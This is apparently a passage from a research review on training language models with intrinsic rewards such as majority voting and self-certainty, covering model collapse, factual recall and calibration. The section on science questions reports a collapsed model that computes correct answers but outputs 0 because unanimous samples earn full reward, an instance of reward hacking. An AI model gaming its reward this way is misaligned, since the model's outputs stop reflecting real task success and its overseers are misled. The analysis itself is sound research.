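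Llama models also gain less than Qwen models before any collapse. Lu and colleagues took the best checkpoint of each Intuitor run and measured a rise from 24.7% to 24.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct across their 12 benchmarks, and from 24.0% to 34.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training with ground truth raised the Llama model to 27.6% and the Qwen model to 36.1%. Much of the difference therefore comes from how readily each model improves with any reward. Zhao and colleagues could not raise the base version of Llama-3.2-3B above near-zero accuracy on MATH with intrinsic rewards, probably because it had never learned the chat format of their prompts.

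A model's starting entropy does not predict how long it will train before collapsing. In both families, the base models that He and colleagues tested had higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that higher entropy goes with larger early gains. The two findings are compatible because high entropy leaves more room for sharpening but does not indicate whether the model's preferred answers are right.

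### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose judging a model's quality by how long it can train before it collapses. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority voting. They reason that sharpening will help a model for longer if its confident answers are mostly right, and that such a model should also benefit more from reinforcement learning with labels.

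If the majority answer to a question is right, all the rewards for that question are correct. If it is wrong, some rewards can still be correct. Suppose five of eight samples give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and two give other wrong answers. Those last two correctly earn 0, so reward accuracy is 25%. It would be zero only if every sample gave either the most common wrong answer or the right one. The reward accuracy below 1% at the Model Collapse Step therefore means that fewer than 1% of the majority answers are right and that almost no samples give other wrong answers.

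To test the idea, the researchers measured how much DAPO training with correct answers improved the AIME 2024 scores of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that took longer to collapse, as measured by the Model Collapse Step, improved more. This measure predicted the gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts and its chance in one. The alternative is unreliable on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses 256 times will almost always choose the right option at least once.

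The test can also be quick. Updating the models after every problem makes voting collapse early. With this setting, the seven models failed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, and their ranking stayed roughly the same as with gentler settings. The researchers estimate that all seven runs together needed 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training the models with correct answers.

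The correlation is based on only seven models. Three collapsed by step 22, and the other four lasted beyond step 110. A difference between these two groups could produce most of the correlation even if the measure cannot rank similar models. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so the measured gains are noisy.

Although He and colleagues describe the Model Collapse Step as requiring no ground truth, this is true only of the training. Measuring the step requires correct answers, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the one that the correct answer would have given. A developer without correct answers could instead watch for the majority-vote reward to approach 1, but this would also happen if the model had become unanimous and right.

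The measure is also of little use for deciding when to stop training. By the time reward accuracy falls below 1%, the model has lost nearly all its accuracy on the training questions, and the best checkpoint comes much earlier.

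## What happens to answers about facts

A model can often correct an arithmetic mistake by working through the problem again, because the question contains everything needed to find the answer. But if the model didn't learn in pretraining what year a little-known architect died, it can rarely work out the year by reasoning. An intrinsic reward can't supply the year either, because it depends only on the model's own outputs.

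A model can, however, hold a fact that it rarely produces. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used labelled reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions directly, without reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy still rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Most of the recovered facts were already in the model, which could usually produce them before training if given 256 attempts.

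Agreement among samples looks like a poor substitute for correct answers on factual questions. A majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained models was only slightly more accurate than their greedy answers. The most useful training questions were those whose correct answer never appeared in 128 samples before training. Training on these alone produced 83% of the full gain, because the correct answer occasionally appeared during training and was rewarded. A majority-vote reward would usually give that rare correct answer 0 and reinforce a more common wrong one. This is an inference, since Yang and colleagues did not test intrinsic rewards.

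### A misconception with 70% of the samples

Suppose a model has to name the hottest planet. It answers "Mercury", a common misconception, in 70% of samples and "Venus", the correct answer, in 30%.

In a group of ten samples with this split, a majority-vote reward gives each "Mercury" an advantage of +0.65 and each "Venus" −1.53. A ground-truth reward would give −0.65 and +1.53, so voting pushes the model in the wrong direction. At the starting probabilities, "Venus" would win only about 13% of seven-sample votes. Over three full updates at $\beta = 1$, the probability of "Mercury" rises from 0.70 to 0.86, then 0.95, then 0.98. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of failure correct-answer extinction. Once "Venus" stops appearing in the samples, no reward can reinforce it.

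The effect of a self-certainty reward depends on whether the model explains its answer. If the answer is a single token, GRPO has no difference in scores to compare, but responses with explanations can score differently. Suppose the responses that choose Mercury because it is closest to the Sun have a self-certainty of 2.4, and those that choose Venus because of its thick atmosphere have 2.2. The advantages are then +0.65 for Mercury and −1.53 for Venus again. If the two scores are swapped, the advantages match those from ground truth.

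Self-certainty could therefore correct a misconception that voting would reinforce, but only if the model writes the true explanation more confidently than the false one. That may be unlikely for a popular misconception, which probably appeared many times in the pretraining data.

Both calculations treat the question in isolation, but in real training the model learns from a batch of questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimated that at practical batch sizes, a question's own reward causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch cause the rest. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimated that the majority-vote update for the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

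The wrong votes did little harm because their errors pushed the model in unrelated directions and cancelled out. Randomly flipping up to 30% of correct labels also left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a rule common to all questions changed it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, though they tested only mathematics. It's unclear whether they are right about facts. Misconceptions about planets and medicine have little content in common, but a tendency to prefer the popular answer could make them push the model in the same direction.

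### An obscure question

Suppose the model's samples for the architect's year of death scatter over 28 different years, with one year at 12%, another at 10% and the other 26 at 3% each. Anyone who asks several times will see that the model doesn't know.

If the leading year keeps winning the vote, five full updates at $\beta = 1$ raise its share from 0.12 to 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and finally 0.95. If the model was well calibrated at the start, its most common answer is right on about 12 of 100 such questions. After sharpening, it is still right on about 12, but about 95% of the samples now agree on each question, so an answer about the architect looks as certain as one about the capital of France.

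In ordinary training, the winning year may not be the one to which the model assigns slightly more probability. With eight samples, all eight years differ about a quarter of the time, and the tie-breaking rule then chooses the pseudo-label. The chosen year gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. EMPO would give all eight the same partial credit, which would leave the model unchanged. Ground-truth rewards would also leave it unchanged if all eight were wrong.

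Entropy rewards assume that confidence tracks correctness, which is not true for the planet question. They also require that good answers already have useful probability, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, and the architect question does not meet this condition.

The outcome could be better if the model is allowed to decline to answer. Suppose it says "I don't know" in 20% of samples and gives no single year in more than 12%. If the vote counts "I don't know" as an answer, that answer wins, and training makes the model give it more often. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect without any training. When answers to factual questions were chosen by majority vote among samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of samples led to more abstentions and fewer false answers. The experiments do not test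 whether training with a majority-vote reward would preserve this effect.

In longer texts, a model can also omit claims it is unsure of. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tried this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), well before the current methods. They had Llama-1-7B write biographies, then used GPT-3.5 to split each biography into separate claims and turn each claim into a question. Llama-1-7B answered every question 20 times, and they used the agreement among its answers as a measure of its confidence in the claim. They then trained Llama-1-7B to prefer biographies with higher average confidence.

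| Llama-1-7B, biographies | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% |
| Preferences from the model's confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% |
| Preferences from checks against Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% |

The confidence-trained model became much more reliable by making fewer claims, but it lost some correct claims along with the false ones. Only the checks against Wikipedia increased the number of correct claims. On medical questions, the confidence method raised the same model's accuracy only from 63.0% to 64.2%. The method relies on GPT-3.5, so it isn't purely intrinsic. It also uses one fixed set of preferences, so its results provide little evidence about rewards that the model recomputes as it changes.

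### Scores on knowledge tests

In the Intuitor experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then tested them on MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-3B scored 37.7% before training and 37.9% after training with self-certainty as the reward. It reached 39.8% when trained with majority voting and 40.3% when trained with correct answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.7% to 31.0% with self-certainty and to 31.5% with correct answers.

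MMLU-Pro tests both recall and reasoning, so these scores can't separate the two. A chemistry question may require the model to remember a constant and then calculate with it. The models trained only on mathematics problems, so any gain more likely comes from better calculation. The score could also stay flat if recall got slightly worse while reasoning got slightly better.

GPQA has the same mixture. In the main TTRL results, Zuo and colleagues trained six models on the test questions without the answers and found an average gain of only 2.4 points, compared with 24.4 on MATH-500. One explanation is that majority voting can't provide the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires. GPQA's multiple-choice format also matters.

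Prabhudesai and colleagues reported larger GPQA gains for RENT, their token-entropy reward, which they again compared with a format-only reward.

| Model | Before | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 17.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.6% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.7% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 24.4% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
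| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 22.5% | 34.0% | 40.0% |

Five of the six models started below 25%, the score for guessing among four options, so they must have been losing points for something other than a lack of knowledge. The format reward alone produced about two thirds of RENT's average gain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, random rewards gave 34.2%, compared with 33.7% for Intuitor and 34.6% for majority voting. With 448 questions, differences of a point or two mean little. RENT's lead is clearer in some models, but there is no sign that any of these rewards uncovered much scientific knowledge.

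The most direct test of majority voting on a knowledge-heavy subject is in medicine. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions, one at a time, with 32 samples per question and without access to the correct answers. The average accuracy of a single answer rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. The gain was 1.7 points on MedMCQA, which consists of exam questions, and 6.6 points on DDXPlus, which asks for a diagnosis.

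However, the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples did not improve, and the outputs became much less varied. Both results are expected from sharpening. Fan and colleagues call this a collapse, which is a strong word given that the model's single answers improved on all four sets. When they replaced the votes with scores from a separate model trained to judge medical reasoning, the average reached 74.0%. Most of the available improvement therefore needed information from outside the model.

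To test whether the medical subject matter or the question format was responsible, Fan and colleagues gave a model the same AMC mathematics problems in free-form and four-option versions. Majority-vote training steadily improved accuracy on the free-form version, but on the multiple-choice version accuracy rose and then collapsed. Wrong free-form answers are spread across many values, as they were in the TTRL run on AIME 2024, whereas with four options many different mistakes lead to the same letter. The share of correct rewards exceeded the share of correct pseudo-labels by 24.6 percentage points in the free-form version and by only 0.1 points in the multiple-choice version.

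This makes poor results on GPQA and medical exams harder to interpret, because the format alone can cause them. Free-form factual questions would be a cleaner test, but there seem to be no published accuracy results on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions, for models trained with entropy, self-certainty or majority-vote rewards. There also seem to be none for TruthfulQA or legal questions. A self-training experiment on trivia questions and a study of high-stakes domains come closest, but both are mainly about calibration.

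TruthfulQA would be especially useful because it targets misconceptions like the one about Mercury. *CARE-RFT* (2026) calculates ECE from agreement among ten answers to each question. This procedure is suitable here, though the paper applies it to models trained on mathematics with correct answers.

### Lost facts or lost answers

The scores so far suggest that short training with intrinsic rewards leaves factual knowledge mostly intact. But the MMLU-Pro results for Qwen2.5-3B come from a run of only 58 updates, and models can lose nearly all their accuracy on mathematics when training continues for much longer.

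Training can also collapse on science questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,024 problems from physics, chemistry and biology. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first and collapsed after 500 steps. The exception under majority voting was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved on both science and mathematics. Self-certainty training collapsed in every setting they tried.

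Two responses from the collapsed Qwen2.5-3B at step 846 suggest that the model retained some of its knowledge after training. One problem asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model used the correct molar mass of sucrose, 342 grams per mole, and calculated the right answer, 68.4 grams, but then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other response, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All the samples agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward.

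In these two cases the model still had the knowledge but no longer used it in its answer. Both examples were chosen to illustrate reward hacking, so we can't tell from them how common this is. The collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues examined wrote random tokens that showed no knowledge, though it may still have had the facts. Yang and colleagues found that even when a correct answer never appeared in 128 samples, labelled training on other facts made it the model's greedy answer 6% to 13% of the time.

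The collapsed model's final answer is a useless 0 whether the earlier training erased the facts or only stopped the model from reporting them, but the difference matters for repair. If brief training on correct answers to some questions also restored the model's answers to unrelated ones, the facts must have survived. If the model recalled only the facts in the new training set, the earlier training had probably erased the rest.

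## What measurements of calibration show

Few studies measure calibration after training with an intrinsic reward, and their results are mixed. Confidence rises in nearly every test that compares a model before and after such training. ECE sometimes falls anyway, because accuracy can rise more than confidence does. The most careful study of confidence in self-training uses no confidence reward and finds a small drift towards overconfidence.

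### ECE before and after training

The most direct evidence comes from *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from the ones that introduced EMPO and wrote *No Free Lunch*. *TTCL* tested public checkpoints from an earlier project that had trained three models on about 14,000 DAPO problems, with self-certainty, token entropy or majority voting as the reward. Most of these models were poor at stating their confidence when asked, so *TTCL* used the mean token probability of the whole response instead. The table's AIME columns average the results for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

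| Model | Reward | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 confidence | MATH500 ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME confidence | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 58.8% | 0.935 | 0.347 | 6.8% | 0.923 | 0.854 |
| | Self-certainty | 61.6% | 0.958 | 0.342 | 5.8% | 0.949 | 0.890 |
| | Token entropy | 77.2% | 0.978 | 0.206 | 11.0% | 0.979 | 0.869 |
| | Majority vote | 72.6% | 0.956 | 0.230 | 6.7% | 0.924 | 0.857 |
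| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 60.6% | 0.911 | 0.305 | 11.1% | 0.910 | 0.799 |
| | Self-certainty | 83.2% | 0.964 | 0.132 | 16.5% | 0.951 | 0.786 |
| | Token entropy | 79.0% | 0.967 | 0.177 | 12.5% | 0.957 | 0.832 |
| | Majority vote | 78.2% | 0.962 | 0.180 | 8.6% | 0.939 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 35.2% | 0.866 | 0.514 | 2.5% | 0.831 | 0.806 |
| | Self-certainty | 47.0% | 0.898 | 0.428 | 2.5% | 0.870 | 0.845 |
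| | Token entropy | 31.0% | 0.899 | 0.589 | 2.1% | 0.864 | 0.844 |
| | Majority vote | 42.0% | 0.890 | 0.470 | 2.9% | 0.851 | 0.822 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training for accuracy without labels does not naturally produce good calibration. This fits the trained models, which are all badly overconfident, but the untrained models were badly overconfident too. Training lowered ECE in eight of nine cases on MATH500 and raised it in 24 of 27 comparisons on AIME, counting each year separately.

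Confidence changed in almost the same way on easy and hard problems. Across all the benchmarks, including AMC, it rose in 44 of 45 comparisons and fell by 0.001 in the other. The effect on calibration depended on how much accuracy rose. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 18.4 points of accuracy on MATH500 and 4.3 points of confidence, so the gap between them narrowed. If its confidence had stayed at 0.935, ECE would have been 0.163 instead of 0.206. On AIME, most models gained little or no accuracy, so the rise in confidence widened the gap.

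The Llama model trained with token entropy shows the clearest harm. Its accuracy on AMC fell from 24.1% to 15.6% while its confidence rose from 0.855 to 0.887, so its ECE rose from 0.615 to 0.730. The reward improved steadily during this training, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have missed the harm.

Two features of the experiment probably make the MATH500 results look better than they should. Some of the accuracy gain may come from better formatting, which lowers ECE even if the model's confidence is no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The models also had little room to become more confident. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 0.935, so its confidence could rise by at most 0.065, and token-entropy training raised it by two thirds of that.

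The results also depend on how confidence is measured. The mean token probability of a response barely changes with difficulty. Qwen3-4B-Base had a confidence of 0.935 on MATH500, where its accuracy was 58.8%, and 0.918 on AIME 2025, where its accuracy was 4.2%. Most tokens in a long solution are easy to predict from the text before them, even when the solution is wrong. In this table, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, apart from rounding, so it is roughly 0.9 minus accuracy. Agreement among samples would start lower and could rise much further, as it did in the long majority-vote runs by He and colleagues.

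Each row also covers a single checkpoint, so the table cannot show whether calibration was better earlier in the run or how much worse it would have become if training had continued until collapse.

Stated confidence is harder to study because most intrinsic rewards do not act on it directly. Zhang and colleagues did train it directly, in an experiment with Qwen3-4B on the AIME 2024 questions. The model answered each question several times and gave a confidence $c_i$ with each answer. It earned one reward for giving the majority answer and a second reward of

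$$-(c_i - \tilde{p}_i)^2$$

where $\tilde{p}_i$ is the share of samples that gave the same answer. If five of eight samples agree, the best confidence to state is 0.625. If all eight agree, the best is 1.

The first reward pushes the samples towards agreement, which raises the target in the second. On four questions that the researchers selected, the samples increasingly agreed on a wrong answer, and the stated confidence rose towards 1.0. These examples show that training a model to report its own agreement accurately does not prevent overconfidence when the samples agree on a wrong answer, though four selected examples cannot show how common this is.

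### How reliable the surest answers are

ECE doesn't measure whether confidence still ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and the checkpoint table has no AUROC. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Less Data Approximates More*, a study of cybersecurity and finance that includes Intuitor as a baseline. They argue that in high-stakes work people can review the answers a model is unsure of, so it matters most that its most confident answers are right. They call a model's confidence faithful if its most confident answers are more accurate than its answers overall, and if accuracy keeps rising as the selection narrows to more confident answers.

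In the main experiments, Intuitor trained Qwen2.5-3B on 3,000 unlabelled questions that a larger model had written. Ma and colleagues then tested the model on CyberMetric, a set of 500 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, and ranked its answers separately by self-certainty, which Intuitor rewards, and by SAR (shifting attention to relevance). SAR compares several sampled responses and gives more weight to the tokens that affect their meaning. No method in the study trains on SAR, so the researchers treat it as more objective than self-certainty.

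| Answers kept | Untrained, by SAR | Intuitor, by SAR | Untrained, by self-certainty | Intuitor, by self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surest 5% (25 answers) | 36% | 72% | 56% | 88% |
| Surest 10% (50 answers) | 56% | 80% | 54% | 88% |
| Surest 20% (100 answers) | 59% | 75% | 57% | 83% |
| All 500 | 55.6% | 70.0% | 55.6% | 70.0% |

The drop from 75% to 72% under SAR, which Ma and colleagues cite as evidence that Intuitor makes a model's surest answers risky, is too small to support that claim. The surest 5% is only 25 answers, of which 18 were correct, and one more correct answer would have raised the share to 76%. The standard error on the 72% is about 9 percentage points.

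The comparison with the untrained model favours Intuitor much more clearly. At every cut-off and by both measures, the trained model's most confident answers were more accurate. This is partly because the trained model was more accurate overall, but self-certainty also became a better predictor of which answers were correct. Before training, the top fifth of answers was 57% accurate, against 55.6% for the full set. After training, the gap was 13 points.

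In this experiment, self-certainty remained useful for ranking even after training had rewarded it. The result comes from one small model and one test, and Intuitor had improved the model's accuracy by 14 points. A run that continued until accuracy collapsed might well give the opposite result.

The study cannot measure calibration in the strict sense, because all its measures depend only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. A model that gave its best answers 99.99% confidence and its worst 99% would score the same as one that used the full range from 0% to 100%, as long as both ranked the answers the same way. Self-certainty also isn't a probability, so it would have to be mapped onto a probability scale before anyone could tell whether a self-certainty of 20 is too high for a model that is right 70% of the time.

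Ma and colleagues also tracked self-certainty during training. It rose steeply under Intuitor. Of the five runs they compared, the Intuitor run trained on the 3,000 questions ended with the highest self-certainty and the lowest accuracy, although its accuracy rose throughout training. Confidence and accuracy therefore rose together, but the sizes of the two increases cannot be compared.

In one example of a confident mistake, the Intuitor model was asked for the main purpose of traceroute, a program that traces the path of data packets through a network. The model went through the four options and declared two of them correct, the right one and "to identify the physical location of network routers". It then chose the wrong one without comparing the two.

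### The claim that RLSF restores calibration

van Niekerk and colleagues say that RLSF restores well-behaved calibration and improves it on every task they examined. They tried two ways of training on its confidence rankings. One trains a separate reward model on the rankings and uses it for reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The other, DPO (direct preference optimization), skips the reward model and makes the higher-ranked answers more probable relative to the lower-ranked ones.

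They measured ECE from the probabilities of the answer tokens or, for multiple-choice questions, of the chosen option. MultiArith contains arithmetic word problems. ARC Easy is a multiple-choice test of school science, and CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The Qwen model has 7 billion parameters and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DPO | ECE before | ECE, PPO | ECE, DPO |
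|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 71.6% | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 50.7% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 96.1% | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |

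The claim holds for four of the six tests with PPO, and ECE rose very slightly in the other two. With DPO, ECE rose in five of the six. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much the smaller differences mean. But the PPO and DPO versions learn from the same kind of ranking and often move ECE in opposite directions, so the confidence ranking alone cannot explain the restored calibration in the PPO runs.

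The largest improvement, on ARC Easy, can be explained by the model's initial underconfidence, though the paper doesn't discuss this explanation. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.03 on average. Its starting ECE was 0.161, so at least 0.13 of that must have been underconfidence. Raising this model's confidence would improve its calibration, just as sharpening at first helps a pretrained model that is nearly always right but gives scattered answers. The result doesn't show what RLSF would do to a model that was already highly confident.

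Phi-2 on CommonsenseQA is the better test because its 54.5% accuracy and ECE of 0.251 leave plenty of room for overconfidence. PPO cut its ECE by 0.055 while its accuracy rose by 6.7 points, which is more than enough to explain the drop in ECE if the model was overconfident throughout. The paper doesn't report mean confidence, so the effect of higher accuracy can't be separated from that of any change in confidence.

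In one CommonsenseQA example, the model was asked what a person gains by thinking hard about a new subject. It wrongly answered "fatigue" both before and after training, but its probability for that answer fell from 0.993 to 0.712, and its probability for the right answer, "knowledge", rose from 0.004 to 0.138. The researchers chose this example to illustrate better calibration, so it shows only that such changes can happen.

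RLSF also differs from the methods that cause the worst collapses because a frozen copy of the model produces the rankings before the main training begins. The trained model cannot raise its score by becoming more confident and then scoring itself again, as it can with Intuitor or TTRL. Some of the benefit is available without this training. When the original Gemma 2 wrote ten answers to each ARC Easy question and kept its most confident answer, its ECE was 0.030, lower than after RLSF.

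### RENT and correlation

Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could make RENT "fail catastrophically", but they describe the model as "well-calibrated overall" because its confidence correlates with its accuracy. They report no ECE or Brier score, and neither of the correlations they report can support that description.

The first correlation is between confidence and accuracy over the course of training. Both rose as Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on AMC and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500. But the gap between two quantities can grow even when they rise together. For example, if confidence at four checkpoints is 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and accuracy is 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, the correlation is perfect, but the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.34.

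The second is a correlation across responses, measured before training. It shows that the model tends to be more certain when it is right, which is discrimination. If a model gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97, the correlation is again perfect, but if half the answers are wrong, the model is overconfident by 0.48 on average.

In the same experiment, however, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy depended on which tokens they measured. It was highest near the end of the response and much lower at the beginning. It was also low for the tokens of the final answer, and they conclude that confidence in those tokens is not well calibrated. Yet this is the confidence a user would most naturally want to know. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so even a wrong answer can be easy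 to predict.

The checkpoints Zhang and colleagues tested are more direct evidence, because one of their three rewards is RENT's. After training with it, Qwen3-4B-Base had a mean confidence of 0.98 on AIME and was right 11% of the time. These are not the models in the RENT paper, but this result makes it unlikely that the reward produces good calibration in general.

The evidence for Intuitor is of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it useful for telling good responses from flawed ones, and they also tested whether it separates a trained model's right answers from its wrong ones. A clear separation would make self-certainty useful for ranking answers, but it would not show how often an answer with a given self-certainty is right.

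### Five rounds of self-training without a reward

Sumit and colleagues studied a simpler loop, in which a model is trained to imitate its own unscored answers. Their results are indirect evidence about intrinsic rewards, but they measured confidence unusually carefully.

They began with Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and 3,000 trivia questions. In each round the model answered every question once, in at most 32 tokens, and then trained on its own answers for two passes. The next round used the updated model. After five rounds the researchers compared the models on 600 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a general knowledge exam. They ran the loop three times with different random seeds.

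| Measure | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Drift from a calibrated start | 0 | +0.049 |

Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, and the change in AUROC was within the noise in every run. But the model became about five percentage points more confident than its accuracy justified.

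The ranking also got worse among the most confident answers, which people rely on most. Of the model's 120 most confident answers, about 104 were right at the start and 96 at the end. Average precision, which gives extra weight to these answers, fell in all three runs by more than chance would explain. AUROC did not show this decline because it weights every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally, including the many pairs in which the model is unsure of both.

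The researchers tested whether calibration degrades before accuracy does. Under the criterion they had set in advance, one run supported this hypothesis and two were inconclusive because the change in raw calibration error was too small. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any run.

That change was small because the starting model was already overconfident. Its mean confidence was 0.963 with an accuracy of 0.573, so its raw ECE was 0.391 and could not get much worse. Over five rounds, the ECE rose by only 0.015. To detect the drift, Sumit and colleagues first calibrated the starting model with a single temperature of about 10.5. They applied the same temperature to the later models and subtracted accuracy from mean confidence. They fitted the temperature on half the questions, measured the drift on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results.

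An example with two options shows why this helps. Suppose training raises the log-odds of the chosen answer from 10.5 to 12.6. The raw probability goes from 0.99997 to 0.999997, a change too small to see in any calibration measure. Dividing the log-odds by 10.5 gives 1.0 and 1.2, so the probability goes from 0.73 to 0.77.

Raw ECE can also mislead in the other direction. Any change that makes such an overconfident model less sure will improve the score, even if the change goes too far. Replacing half the model's answers with correct ones improved raw ECE by 0.072, but measured from the calibrated start, the model had become underconfident by 0.190.

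**Why confidence rose.** Training a model to imitate exact samples from its own distribution should leave its confidence unchanged on average, so Sumit and colleagues looked for ways the loop departed from that ideal. In the standard loop, the entropy of the answers the model wrote for its own training fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Drift |
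|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling (standard) | 0.795 | +0.049 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 0.856 | +0.026 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 0.881 | −0.003 |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 0.944 | −0.017 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1.003 | −0.073 |

Most of the loss of entropy came from fitting each answer twice. Part of that loss was due to training for longer. A control made two passes over half the answers, which takes as many steps as one pass over all of them. The single pass kept more entropy than the control, so repetition also has an effect of its own.

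Top-p sampling accounted for the rest. It left the model only its most likely token at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, so a sharper model produces even more uniform training data for the next round. When the researchers removed both causes, entropy stayed flat. They ran that version and the one with two passes and exact sampling only once each.

One experiment comes close to an intrinsic reward. The model trained only on the half of its answers in which it was most confident, and its drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 when it trained on a random half. That difference is as large as the drift of the standard loop. This was also a single run, but it is the study's only direct comparison between selecting answers by confidence and selecting them at random.

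The results probably understate the effect of an intrinsic reward on calibration. The loop pushes systematically towards confident answers only through these side effects, whereas a majority-vote or entropy reward does so in every update. Accuracy also held up over the five rounds of imitation, so the experiment does not test what happens to calibration when accuracy collapses.

### Repeated revision of the same answer

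Huang and colleagues found rising overconfidence in a different kind of self-improvement, which mostly involves no training. A model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, revises the answer and repeats the process. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on all 57 subjects of MMLU, and measured confidence from token probabilities.

With a basic prompt, Llama-2's ECE tended to rise over successive rounds, and its accuracy generally fell. The distilled model's ECE started much higher and stayed high, although its accuracy eventually improved. By the fifth round, both models' high-confidence answers had become less accurate. ECE was usually lower when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, especially for Llama-2.

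No weights change in these experiments, so the overconfidence cannot come from a reward. A likelier cause is the growing text before the answer. After several rounds, this text includes the model's earlier answers and its comments on them, which makes a token that repeats them easy to predict. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that the text before an answer can change the answer's probability more than the choice of ECE formula does. Some of the decline occurred because Llama-2's longer reasoning eventually pushed the conversation past the model's 4,096-token limit, which lowered accuracy.

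Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models for five passes on self-correction examples prepared by another group. Llama-2 then had higher accuracy and lower ECE than with the basic prompt alone, but fine-tuning gave the distilled model the lowest accuracy of all the methods tried and one of the highest ECEs. The researchers suggest that the data suited the weaker model and clashed with the way the stronger one had learned to reason. Because the examples came from outside the model, Llama-2's improvement is not evidence that a model can calibrate itself.

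These results are often easy to confuse with those for intrinsic rewards because papers call all of them self-improvement. Repeated revision changes the prompt, imitation changes the weights without scoring the answers, and an intrinsic reward changes the weights to favour confident answers. Overconfidence appears in all three settings, but evidence about its cause in one does not apply to another.

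### Letters, ties and noise

Several of these studies use multiple-choice questions, where confidence is easy to read from the probability of a letter. But models often favour particular letters whatever the question. Suppose a model gives "A" an average log-probability of −1.0 over a whole test and "B" an average of −2.0. On one question it gives them −1.2 and −1.6. By these raw scores, it chooses A with about 60% confidence. After subtracting each letter's average, the scores are −0.2 and +0.4, and it chooses B with about 65% confidence.

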